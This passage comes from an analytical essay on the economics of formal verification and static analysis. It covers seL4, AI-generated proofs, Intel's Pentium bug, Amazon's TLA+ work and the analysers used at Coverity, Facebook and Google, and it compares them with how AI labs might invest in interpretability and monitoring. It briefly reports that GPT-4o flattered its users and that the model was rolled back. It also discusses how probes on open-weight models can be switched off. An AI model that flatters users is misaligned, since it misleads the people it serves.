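seL4 did find users, mostly where a break-in could be disastrous. It has protected autonomous aircraft for years. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none managed it. It also runs in national security systems, in an aircraft-to-ground voice system and, since 2024, in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO.

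That list is short for a kernel that anyone can use for free. Potts and colleagues mentioned that kernels from their earlier research, which had no such proof, were already in more than two billion mobile and embedded devices. Those kernels had a head start and a large phone market, but the contrast suggests that buyers wanted a small, fast kernel and cared little whether anyone had proved it correct.

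The most immediate obstacle to using seL4 was that it came without a file system, networking or device drivers, so each adopter had to build or port them. Heiser acknowledges that designing a good system on top of seL4 takes rare expertise, and that most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. He thinks usability was the biggest barrier, and that ready-made systems have now largely removed it. One of these, LionsOS, is simple enough that a second-year student wrote a network driver for it in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent.

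Keeping the proofs up to date also takes work. The proof base has grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million as the kernel gained features and support for more processors. Verification of new features can lag by years. In 2018, researchers described an extension for controlling processor time, and Heiser expects its verification to finish in 2027. An analysis of the kernel's longest possible response time went out of date when Arm, the chip designer, stopped publishing the timings the analysis relied on. But Potts and colleagues note that re-running a proof after a change shows at once whether it broke a guarantee, while conventional certification requires an expensive new review.

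Few buyers demanded proof. Even the top level of the Common Criteria required formal proof only down to a detailed design, with informal links from there to the code. A company that paid for a proof of the code itself earned no higher certification for it. Governments provide much of the money for seL4's continuing verification. Heiser lists DARPA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency as funders. Some companies, however, such as Intel and Amazon, have paid for proofs without a legal mandate, and makers of aircraft software can use formal methods towards certification.

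A wider survey supports this picture of narrow use. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), Huang, Ebersold and colleagues looked for formally verified software that had been put into real use. They searched the literature and, from December 2020, circulated a questionnaire. Responses covered 20 systems, of which 10 were relevant. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates from all sources, and their extended survey describes more than 30. Many were in fields where failure is dangerous or security matters most, such as transport, aviation, nuclear power and cryptography.

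Huang and colleagues list 250 person-years of effort for 150,000 lines of code at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, but less than one for a cryptographic library of 31,000 lines. They list 31.2 person-years for seL4, more than the usual figure of 25, perhaps because they include later proofs. The projects proved different properties with different tools, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effort a new project would need. The survey also includes only systems that reached users, so it doesn't count the companies that tried verification and gave up, or estimated the effort and never started.

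In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the Substack author astrangeattractor argues that engineers need a precise mathematical account of a programming language before they can prove anything about a program written in it, and that older languages such as COBOL may lack one. Developing that account is another fixed cost that someone has to pay before the first proof begins.

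### Proofs written by AI

In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI was about to change these economics. Language models often make things up, but this does little harm in a proof, because a small, trusted program rejects any proof with an invalid step and the model tries again. Earlier, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, had found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many difficult steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project.

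The prediction came true in less than a year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to widely used software to find what makes it crash.

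Each such test has an entry point that feeds input to the library. A test can try only some of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the tests into statements about every input under 64 MB. For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq verified the results. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

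Published counts of the proof code disagree. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives its count in the title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. The first figure is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, and the second is 5,000 times. Neither is a good measure of how much Claude achieved, because a shorter proof of the same fact is generally better.

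The guarantees are much narrower than seL4's. A compression library proven not to crash could still return the wrong data, which a proof of functional correctness would rule out. The proofs also assume a simplified version of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time, and they don't cover the rest of each library. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a longer list.

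The proofs are also limited to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the far more widely used x86. This limit may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program on Linux. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 used AI models guided by human experts, and they want to make the method reusable.

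AI can also prove more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a Google DeepMind system to prove several properties of the code behind the Signal messaging service. One was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't read messages from before the theft. A person guided one AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents, working unsupervised, then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal's existing machine code. AI has made similar progress in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalise for years.

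### The difficulty of saying what to prove

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and some specialists think writing that statement is now the hard part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case from Anthropic, where the head of Claude Code had a model translate one of the company's software packages into formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that this kind of exercise doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions, though their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in all three.

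An example from mathematics shows how much work is left for people when a computer checks the proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with computer-checked proofs, and four weeks later mathematicians were still arguing about whether the formal version of one result meant what OpenAI said it meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Louadi, 2026) measured the files. The proofs came to 20.6 MB. The statements, which people have to check, came to just 55.6 KB, but they contained 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of ones that mathematicians had already vetted, so only experts could check them.

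A fault can also lie in the software that a verified program runs on. In *log who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with many random inputs and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime that the program ran on.

These are good reasons to read a claim of "formally verified" carefully, but they don't cancel the savings. Writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and proofs were what made seL4 so expensive. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that an expert must review, one for every 250 lines that a machine can check. That is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in it could undermine the result. But the processor model doesn't depend on Signal, so later projects can reuse it. Klein had expected the same of his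 team's model of C, which would be expensive to validate but could then be used for many certifications.

How much specification work remains depends on the property. Anthropic's project didn't need a separate definition of good behaviour for each of its 123 libraries, because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them and the tests already existed. Signal's security properties took far more thought to specify. An AI lab that wanted to prove that a model never flatters its users would also have a difficult property to specify.

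### What the fall in price changed

seL4's history shows that paying the fixed cost once may not be enough. Its creators and their funders had already paid for the proof, and they gave it away with the kernel. Adopters still faced a second fixed cost, because they had to learn the system and build the missing software around it. Most companies had no customers who would pay extra for the result, so they kept patching. Interpretability tools could meet the same fate if labs can download them but need months of specialist work to fit them to each model.

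In 2026 AI cut the labour of writing proofs and made unproved software more dangerous. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. In the break-even formula, F fell while v, the value of avoiding failures, rose. Companies that had held off for 17 years could now start at a much lower price, and it is hard to say that they were wrong to wait. But the price fell partly because others hadn't waited. Claude's proofs relied on a proof checker that other people had spent years building, and seL4's developers had shown that proofs about real systems code were possible.

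AI could reduce the cost of interpretability just as quickly, since much of the work is labelling features, gathering examples and running experiments. But a small program can reject every invalid proof, which is a great advantage for automation. No comparable check exists for explanations of what a neural network is doing. An AI could produce thousands of plausible explanations in a day, but the lab would still have to pay for experiments to find out which were true.

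## Intel and Amazon: formal verification without a legal mandate

Most software makers did not adopt seL4, but Intel and Amazon paid to formally verify their own products even though no law required it. Intel expanded this work after a fault in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million. Amazon started because some faults in its storage services could have permanently destroyed customers' data.

### The Pentium division fault

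Intel launched the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of dividing numbers. It works like long division, but each step produces two binary digits of the answer and looks up its result in a table of 2,048 entries, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If one result is slightly too large, a negative result at the next step corrects it. But five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2, an error the method can't correct.

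Intel blamed a script that had dropped the entries while copying the table. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He concluded from their pattern that Intel had instead made a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end.

Pratt's *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995) explains how testing can miss such a fault. Engineers try to test every part of a chip that a calculation can reach, so if they wrongly believe that a table entry is unreachable, they write no test for it. Random tests have a better chance of finding the fault, but only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, or about one every 75 minutes on a finished chip dividing non-stop. Before the chip exists, engineers have to test a simulation, which is far slower. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium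 4 Microprocessor* reports that, for that later chip, several thousand computers simulated about 238 billion clock cycles in total, which a real chip completes in a few minutes.

Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, when the Pentium was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it independently and told others. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated one error every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement.

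Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel about the danger, and Nicely is the only person he knows of who noticed the fault in actual use. The bill therefore came from angry customers much more than from wrong answers. Intel's 1994 annual report lists it as a pretax charge of $475 million, about 4% of that year's $11.5 billion in revenue. The lasting damage is harder to judge, because Pentium computer sales set records even that December, and the architect of Intel's next processor thought the publicity might have helped the company overall.

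Programmers found a workaround that adjusted risky pairs of numbers before dividing them, but it protected only the programs that included it. Intel could not correct the chips themselves, because the Pentium's internal instructions were in permanent memory. Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, had room for small patches. Intel had added this feature for debugging and then found it useful for repairs.

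### From extra proofs to fewer tests

Intel had helped fund academic research on verification since 1990, before the recall, according to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016). Intel formed its own research group in early 1995. By 1998 the group had verified the Pentium Pro's whole floating-point unit, the part of a chip that calculates with fractions and very large or small numbers.

The main technique is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulation feeds particular 0s and 1s into a circuit, while a symbolic one feeds in letters that stand for either value. O'Leary's example is a circuit that adds two binary digits, *p* and *q*. A single run produces two formulas:

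carry = *p* AND *q*

sum = (*p* AND NOT *q*) OR (*q* AND NOT *p*)

A program then checks that these match the specification for every value of *p* and *q*. This saves little work with only four cases, but an operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far more than anyone could test. For operations such as multiplication and division, the formulas grow too large to handle, so engineers split the problem into pieces and prove that the pieces together cover the whole problem.

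Intel's engineers wrote more than 10,000 proofs for the Pentium 4, mostly about floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding. The proofs exposed just over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that the project recorded before making the first chips. Bentley believes that the other checks done before then would have missed about 20 of these. Two of the 20 were arithmetic errors that could have led to another recall, and one of those two would have affected about one random multiplication in 5 × 10²⁰.

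Finding a hundred bugs out of nearly 8,000 may not impress a manager, even if two of them could have been disastrous. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* why Intel's projects often got a low return on proofs. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and so gets most of the credit. Adding a modest amount of proof finds nothing new, and adding a large amount finds only a few more bugs at high cost. Verifying part of a component doesn't save much testing either, because testers exercise the known cases partly in the hope of hitting ones nobody thought of.

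For the Core i7, Kaivola's team used formal verification to replace most of the testing of the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out its more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. They kept the early tests but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred. The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at a time, which was about the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger.

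Three bugs got through to the first chips, the lowest number for any cluster. Two more escaped the proofs but were caught by tests of the whole chip. Of these five, three came from mistakes in the specifications and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time. The result shows that proof could validate a cluster at a similar cost to testing, but not that proof beats testing everywhere, because clusters differ in difficulty. The team already had methods, code and experience from earlier processors, and thought that others would probably need the same.

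### Why a chip maker gains more than a software maker

When a serious fault is found after release, a chip maker may have to replace the product, while a software company can usually send out an update. Preventing each such fault is therefore worth far more to a chip maker, so v in the break-even formula was very large for Intel.

At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the Core i7 verification work cost roughly $6 million. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $475 million recall by 1.3 percentage points. O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar fault at $12 billion, given how many chips Intel was selling by then. At that cost, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. The reduction needed was even smaller in practice, because most of the $6 million replaced money that Intel would otherwise have spent on testing.

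Testing a chip is also expensive. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that verification of all kinds takes roughly half of a project's time. Siemens EDA sells verification tools and may have an interest in a high figure, but even if the true share were much lower, proofs could still replace a lot of testing.

Intel could also reuse much of the work, which kept its rebuild share low. Each new processor has to run old programs, so the correct answer to a division stays the same even if the circuit changes. Many of Intel's arithmetic proofs descend from those for the Pentium 4. Engineers keep the names and timing of a design's signals in a separate layer of code, so for a new chip they can rewrite that layer and leave much of the proof alone. Intel found another floating-point bug when it reran the Pentium 4 proofs on the first chip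 derived from the Pentium 4. O'Leary considers the cost of re-verifying more important than the cost of verifying the first time.

Intel's ability to pay for experts doesn't by itself explain when it took up formal verification, since it had billions in revenue before 1994 but set up its research group only after the fault. Much smaller companies have done similar work. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) describes formal verification at Centaur, a processor designer in Texas that had about 100 employees at the time. Three of them, helped by several consultants, did the work with tools built on free software. They found a bug in the circuit for adding and subtracting that affected exactly one pair of numbers.

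Centaur's larger competitors also used formal verification. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes proofs for a series of AMD processors. More than a third of custom chip design projects now use some formal checking, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*. So the economics of chips seem to matter more than the wealth of any one company. A company still needs some experts, though a few can be enough. Centaur's first project was a proof by two specialists, and Slobodová and colleagues say that verification engineers need extensive training.

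### Amazon checks its designs

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, has less obvious reasons to pay for proof, because it runs its software on its own machines and can change it at any time. But its storage services keep copies of customers' data on many machines, any of which can fail at any moment, and a mistake in how those machines coordinate can lose data that no update will bring back. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) gives this as a reason to prevent such bugs instead of reacting to them.

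From 2011, Amazon's engineers described their most delicate designs in TLA+, a language for specifying systems mathematically. An engineer writes down the states a system can be in, the steps that can change them (including crashes and lost messages), and the properties that must always hold, such as "no stored data is ever lost". A program called a model checker then tries every order of events in a limited version of the system. If a property fails, the program prints the steps that led to the failure. The method checks only the design. The engineers had no way to prove that the finished code followed it, so the guarantee is much weaker than seL4's, but it takes much less work to get.

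The best-known result concerns DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in 2012. Its designer had already tested the system heavily and written informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks, and the model checker found a way to lose data that took at least 35 steps to reach. An earlier version of the paper, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists what the method achieved on six components:

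| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage: moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB: copying data between machines | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS virtual disks: volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, 1 missed |
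| Lock manager: copying data between machines | 318 | 1 bug; a bold optimisation shown to be safe |

In total, about 3,000 lines of specification exposed ten bugs in the existing designs. The model checker missed a bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check the relevant property.

Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers of all levels learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time. At $300,000 a year, three weeks of an engineer's time costs about $17,000. TLA+ therefore had almost none of the upfront cost that kept most companies away from seL4. Even so, its supporters at Amazon had to work to persuade their colleagues. They avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" and called their presentation "Debugging Designs".

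### Lighter methods and faster services

In 2023 Amazon Web Services counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code. But Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once it spread beyond the first teams. The early figure of two to three weeks probably reflects people who were keen to learn it.

Amazon responded by making the method easier to use. Since 2019 it has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as communicating components, much as they already think of their services. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone reading a file gets the latest version immediately. PObserve, a tool built in 2023, checks the logs of running systems against the P specification, which helps engineers find where the code departs from the design.

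Many teams use methods weaker than proof. They generate many random inputs and check that a stated property always holds, or they run a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the order of events. They also cause failures on purpose. Amazon's online store ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. A formal specification makes these tests more useful because it defines the right answer in each case, and one specification can serve several purposes.

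Verification also made services faster. Engineers often leave in extra locks, messages and waiting times because they can't tell which ones are safe to remove. With a checked design, they can remove one and check whether the design still works. On Aurora, another of Amazon's databases, this cut the messaging needed to commit a transaction across machines from two round trips to one and a half. Separately, engineers rewrote the code for RSA encryption on Amazon's own processors and proved the new version correct. It handled up to 94% more operations in the same time, so at best the same work would need about half the computing.

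A benefit like this changes the break-even sum. If a tool brings in a one-off commercial gain B, the break-even number becomes

n* = (F − B) / (c_f − c_i + v)

In the example where the tools cost $20 million and each fix saves $150,000, a gain of $15 million would lower the break-even point from 133 fixes to 33. If B exceeds F, the tools recover their cost before anyone uses them to fix a fault. Managers can also measure a faster database more easily than a prevented failure.

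### One proof for every access policy

Amazon does pay for full proofs on its most critical security code, such as the software that decides who may see or change a piece of data. Customers set the rules in access policies, which they can write in Cedar, a language Amazon introduced in 2023. Cedar's developers proved that a reference version of it has several security properties. They then ran that version and the one customers use on the same inputs and compared the answers.

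Every policy written in Cedar relies on the same software, so Amazon pays for the proof once, however many customers it has. If the proof had cost $5 million, that would be half a cent per access decision over a billion decisions, and a negligible amount over a trillion. Amazon also designed Cedar so that programs can analyze the policies. Such a program can check every possible request at once to determine, for instance, whether a policy would ever let a stranger in. The customer doesn't need an expert or a new proof. In the formula, c_i is close to zero and the number of uses is very large, as with a probe that runs on every conversation.

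Wealth and expertise explain these later projects better than the first ones. Almost any software company can spare an engineer for a few weeks, and the first users taught themselves. But Amazon also developed its own language and tools, and Brooker and Desai still list the steep learning curve and the need for specialist knowledge as the main barriers. A poorer company could have copied the work on DynamoDB, but probably not the whole programme.

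All of this evidence comes from employees who promoted the methods. They don't publish a budget or say how many teams tried TLA+ and gave up, and the claim that nothing else would have found certain bugs is their own judgement. Still, Amazon kept paying for 14 years without being forced to, which is hard to explain if the methods helped little.

### What an AI lab could not patch

A lab that runs a model on its own computers can often correct it within hours. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on the night its staff recognised that the model was flattering users, and took about a day to restore the old version. The comparison with Intel is weak for faults like that, because the lab faces a few days of embarrassment rather than a recall.

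A lab loses that control if it releases open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. It can offer a corrected version, but it can't take back the old copies or make people switch. A fault in such a model is therefore harder to fix than the Pentium's, because Intel could replace the chips, but it may cost the lab less. Intel paid because customers had bought a chip and wanted a working one, whereas people who downloaded a model for free have nothing to return. An unpatchable fault makes a company spend on prevention only if the company bears the cost of the fault.

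Open weights also affect which tools are worth buying. Anyone who runs the model can switch off a probe, so monitoring protects only those who want it. An audit before release is more useful, because the lab can still fix what it finds or decide not to release the model. Theft has the same effect as release, except that the lab doesn't choose when it happens. The lab would probably do better to spend on security first, since a stolen copy would keep only the protections built into its parameters.

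Irreversible harm is the closest match to Amazon's case. A model that acts on a user's behalf could delete files or send money before anyone notices, and correcting the model the next day would not restore either. That favours a monitor fast enough to stop an action before it happens. Labs would have to weigh it against simpler protections, such as backups, limited permissions and a person's approval for risky steps. If interpretability tools cost $20 million, then to pay for themselves they would have to lower the chance of a $475 million loss by about 4 percentage points beyond what those protections already achieve.

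A commercial side benefit, such as cheaper monitoring or fewer rounds of retraining, might persuade a lab sooner. Supporters of formal verification at Amazon won over engineers by offering help with debugging, and an interpretability team could make the same offer to the people who train models. But Amazon's engineers were willing to remove safeguards because the model checker had tried every case in the design they gave it. Interpretability tools provide less certain evidence, so a lab would have less reason to take similar risks.

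## Static analysis at Coverity, Facebook and Google

Amazon's engineers had to write a specification before a model checker could find anything. Static analysis mostly doesn't require one, so it is the easiest of these methods to start using, but for years programmers ignored many of its warnings. Coverity, Facebook and Google all learned that finding faults was easier than getting programmers to fix them.

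### How an analyser finds a fault

A pointer is a variable that holds the address of something in memory. A null pointer holds no valid address, and a program that tries to read through one usually crashes. These four lines of C contain that fault:

```
user = find_user(name);
if (user == NULL)
    report("no such user");
print(user->email);
```

An analyser tracks the possible values of each variable as it reads the code. After the first line, `user` could be null, because `find_user` returns null if nobody has that name. The second line splits the program into two paths. The last line works on the path where `user` is valid, but on the path where `user` is null, the program reports the problem and then continues to the last line and crashes. The analyser prints a warning that describes this second path. A tester would find the fault only by trying a name that isn't in the system.

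If `report` ended the program instead of returning, the fault would disappear, but an analyser that doesn't examine `report` would still print the warning, which would now be a false positive. Its designers could make it suppress warnings on any path through a function it hasn't examined. That would remove the false positive, but it would also hide the real fault in the original version. Examining every function would settle this case but take more computing, and no analyser can be right about every possible program.

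Designers therefore have to choose between missing more bugs and reporting more false positives. Those who want to miss no bugs treat doubtful paths as possible, which produces many false positives. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which over 95% of null-pointer warnings from leading open-source analysers were wrong on large projects such as the Linux kernel.

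Deeper analysis can find faults that a person would struggle to spot. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Facebook's analyser Infer found a function that could return null and a later line that used the result without checking it. The null came from another function several calls down, and the full path had 61 steps. Infer can follow such paths through millions of lines of code because it writes a short summary of each function, including whether it can return null, and reuses that summary wherever other code calls the function. When a programmer changes one function, Infer doesn't have to reanalyse the whole program, so its rebuild share is low.

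### Coverity's customers

Coverity, a company founded on academic research, began selling an analyser in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Its founders and staff describe the experience in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010). They aimed to find as many serious faults as possible with few false positives, rather than to prove that code was free of faults. Their tool skipped code that was hard to analyse.

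Coverity paid much of the fixed cost itself. An analyser has to read code before it can check it, and every compiler accepts a slightly different version of C. The company kept some of its best engineers working full-time on handling these differences, and bought obsolete compilers on eBay. Before a sale, one of its engineers set up the tool on the customer's code and presented the faults it found, usually within a day or two.

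Some customers didn't believe the warnings. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one item past the end of an array, which it doesn't. Another thought a loop always runs at least once. Bessey and colleagues found that people often labelled a warning false if they didn't understand it. Other customers understood the warning but didn't care. When Coverity's staff pointed out a fault that would crash the product, some shrugged and said someone would call them about it.

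When more than about 30% of warnings were false, Coverity's users began to ignore the tool, including its true warnings. Coverity aimed for less than 20%, and usually accepted missing some faults to achieve it. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Its staff could find these errors without much difficulty but couldn't explain them to many users. They used their most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings, because users never saw the suppressed warnings and so didn't need to understand them.

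Customers also resisted improvements to the tool. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the count rose to 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone his staff's work, and that the old version had missed so much. Managers wanted a count that fell over time, and some companies never upgraded. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, which ruled out many better methods of analysis.

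Interviews with programmers support much of this. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues spoke to 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company and four of them graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 14 complained about the output, including the volume of warnings, and 19 said many tools didn't explain their results well enough. Nineteen also stressed that a tool had to fit into the way they worked. The sample is small, and it includes only people who had used an analyser, so it can't show how many developers had never heard of one.

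### Facebook: the same analysis at a different time

Facebook didn't pay for Infer's early development. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Infer grew out of academic work done between 2005 and 2011. Two of the researchers founded a start-up, Monoidics, to sell it, and Facebook acquired the tool and its team in 2013.

According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019), Facebook at first ran Infer once a night over its entire Android codebase. The Infer team went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. Facebook then ran Infer on each change when a programmer submitted it for code review, in which colleagues read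 a change before it joins the main code. Developers now fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false positives had not changed.

Developers gave two reasons. A warning from the overnight list forced them to drop their current task and recall another piece of code, sometimes written by someone who had left the company. During code review, they already had the code in mind, and the warning was usually about something they had just written. To keep up with developers, Infer had to finish in 15 to 20 minutes on average, and it reported only new faults by default.

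This wasn't a controlled experiment. The overnight trial involved at most 30 issues, and they came from code that had already survived testing and use, so the faults may have mattered less. Google found a similar difference when it surveyed its developers, who considered 74% of the issues shown while compiling new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those in code already in the main codebase. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from showing people faults that mattered more. Either way, a company gets more fixes by checking new changes than by sending out lists of old faults.

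Deeper analysis did matter at Facebook once programmers were reading the warnings. In 2017 the company looked at fixes for null pointers, security faults and data races (a type of concurrency error). More than half concerned paths through several functions, which a simpler analyser would have missed. Engineers converting the Android app to run several tasks at once asked for Infer's concurrency checker before it was ready, and developers fixed over 2,500 of its warnings in a year. Coverity had given up trying to explain warnings of this kind. Facebook's engineers wanted them because they were about to face concurrency errors and knew how hard such errors were to debug.

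Another analyser, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy faults in the code behind Facebook's website. It comments on a programmer's change only for its most reliable types of warning. Less certain warnings go to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list for specialists, who can tolerate more false positives because a missed fault could expose users' data. Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs found at Facebook, more than either manual reviews or the rewards paid to outside researchers for reporting bugs.

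### Google: three failures and a ceiling

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's three attempts to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a free analyser for Java code. In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few people visited. Next, a small team sorted the warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640.

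Google's third attempt showed warnings during code review, the approach that worked well at Facebook, but Google abandoned the system in 2011. Developers had lost confidence because of false positives, and members of the same team saw different warnings because of their individual settings. Some results also arrived late or out of date, according to *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015). In 2014 only 35 developers at Google still ran FindBugs themselves, 20 of them just once.

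Its successor, Tricorder, is a platform that runs many small analysers during code review. Google judges them by what it calls effective false positives, which are warnings that developers see and don't act on. A correct warning that nobody understands therefore counts against the analyser. Each warning has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can click "Please fix" or authors can apply a suggested correction. The team calculates

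not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

where N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". Under the 2015 rules, an analyser at 10% or more went on probation, and the team could switch it off immediately above 25%. By 2018 the team was disabling analysers above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to remove one for good.

In January 2018 developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, "Please fix" 5,000 times and "Apply fix" 3,000 times, so about 3% of the clicks were "Not useful". The true rate of unhelpful warnings was probably higher, because people can ignore a warning without clicking. Still, the clicks led to improvements. For example, one check warned about extra arguments to a text-formatting function, and about once a week somebody complained that it was wrong, although it was right every time. The team reworded the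 message to explain which formatting codes the function accepted, and the complaints stopped.

Google also turned its most reliable checks into compiler errors, which stop a program from building. Before switching on a check, a central team found every existing instance of the fault in the codebase and prepared corrections, which programmers only had to approve. Of the developers who received them, 57% were happy to have them and only 2% objected. In 2015 two or three people maintained Tricorder, while teams across the company contributed most of the analysers.

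Google did not use deep analysis like Infer's across its codebase. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say the upfront investment in infrastructure "would be prohibitive" and that plenty of simple checks remained to be built. Google was rich enough to afford it, so they presumably meant the benefits didn't justify the cost. One reason may be that Google could release a corrected version of its server software cheaply, while Facebook had to wait for people to update the apps on their phones. Preventing a fault was therefore worth more to Facebook, as it was to Intel. Facebook's Zoncolan checks server code, which it can correct at any time, but a correction can't undo a leak of private data.

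### The cost of reading a warning

An analyser that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive to use, because programmers have to check its warnings. If a warning takes *t* minutes to check and a share *p* of warnings are real, programmers spend *t* / *p* minutes for each real fault they find. Du and colleagues studied 433 warnings at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and found that 328 were false. Developers took 10 to 20 minutes to check each warning. At 15 minutes per warning, they spent about 62 minutes per real fault, compared with about 17 if only 10% of the warnings had been false. This time is part of c_i in the break-even formula, so false positives can wipe out the savings meant to repay the fixed cost.

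Tencent kept its analyser anyway, because it made the tool a compulsory part of code review. Developers examine every warning, and a second reviewer checks the ones they reject. So a company can make people use a noisy tool if it is willing to pay for their time. Google's management usually gave no such order, so its tool builders had to persuade developers to use their tools.

The successful tools also spared each programmer the upfront work. Coverity's engineers set up the tool for customers, and central teams did the same at Facebook and Google. A programmer who received a warning had nothing to install and no new language to learn. seL4's adopters, in contrast, had to learn the system and build much of the software around it. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, O'Hearn calls the gradual approach "pay as you go" verification. He contrasts it with "pay upfront" verification, in which a company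 writes many specifications and complete proofs before it sees any benefit. O'Hearn helped to develop Infer, and the Coverity and Google accounts also come from people who built the tools, so they may exaggerate their success. But they are frank about the failures, which are the best evidence that programmers may not fix the real faults a tool finds.

### When AI writes the code

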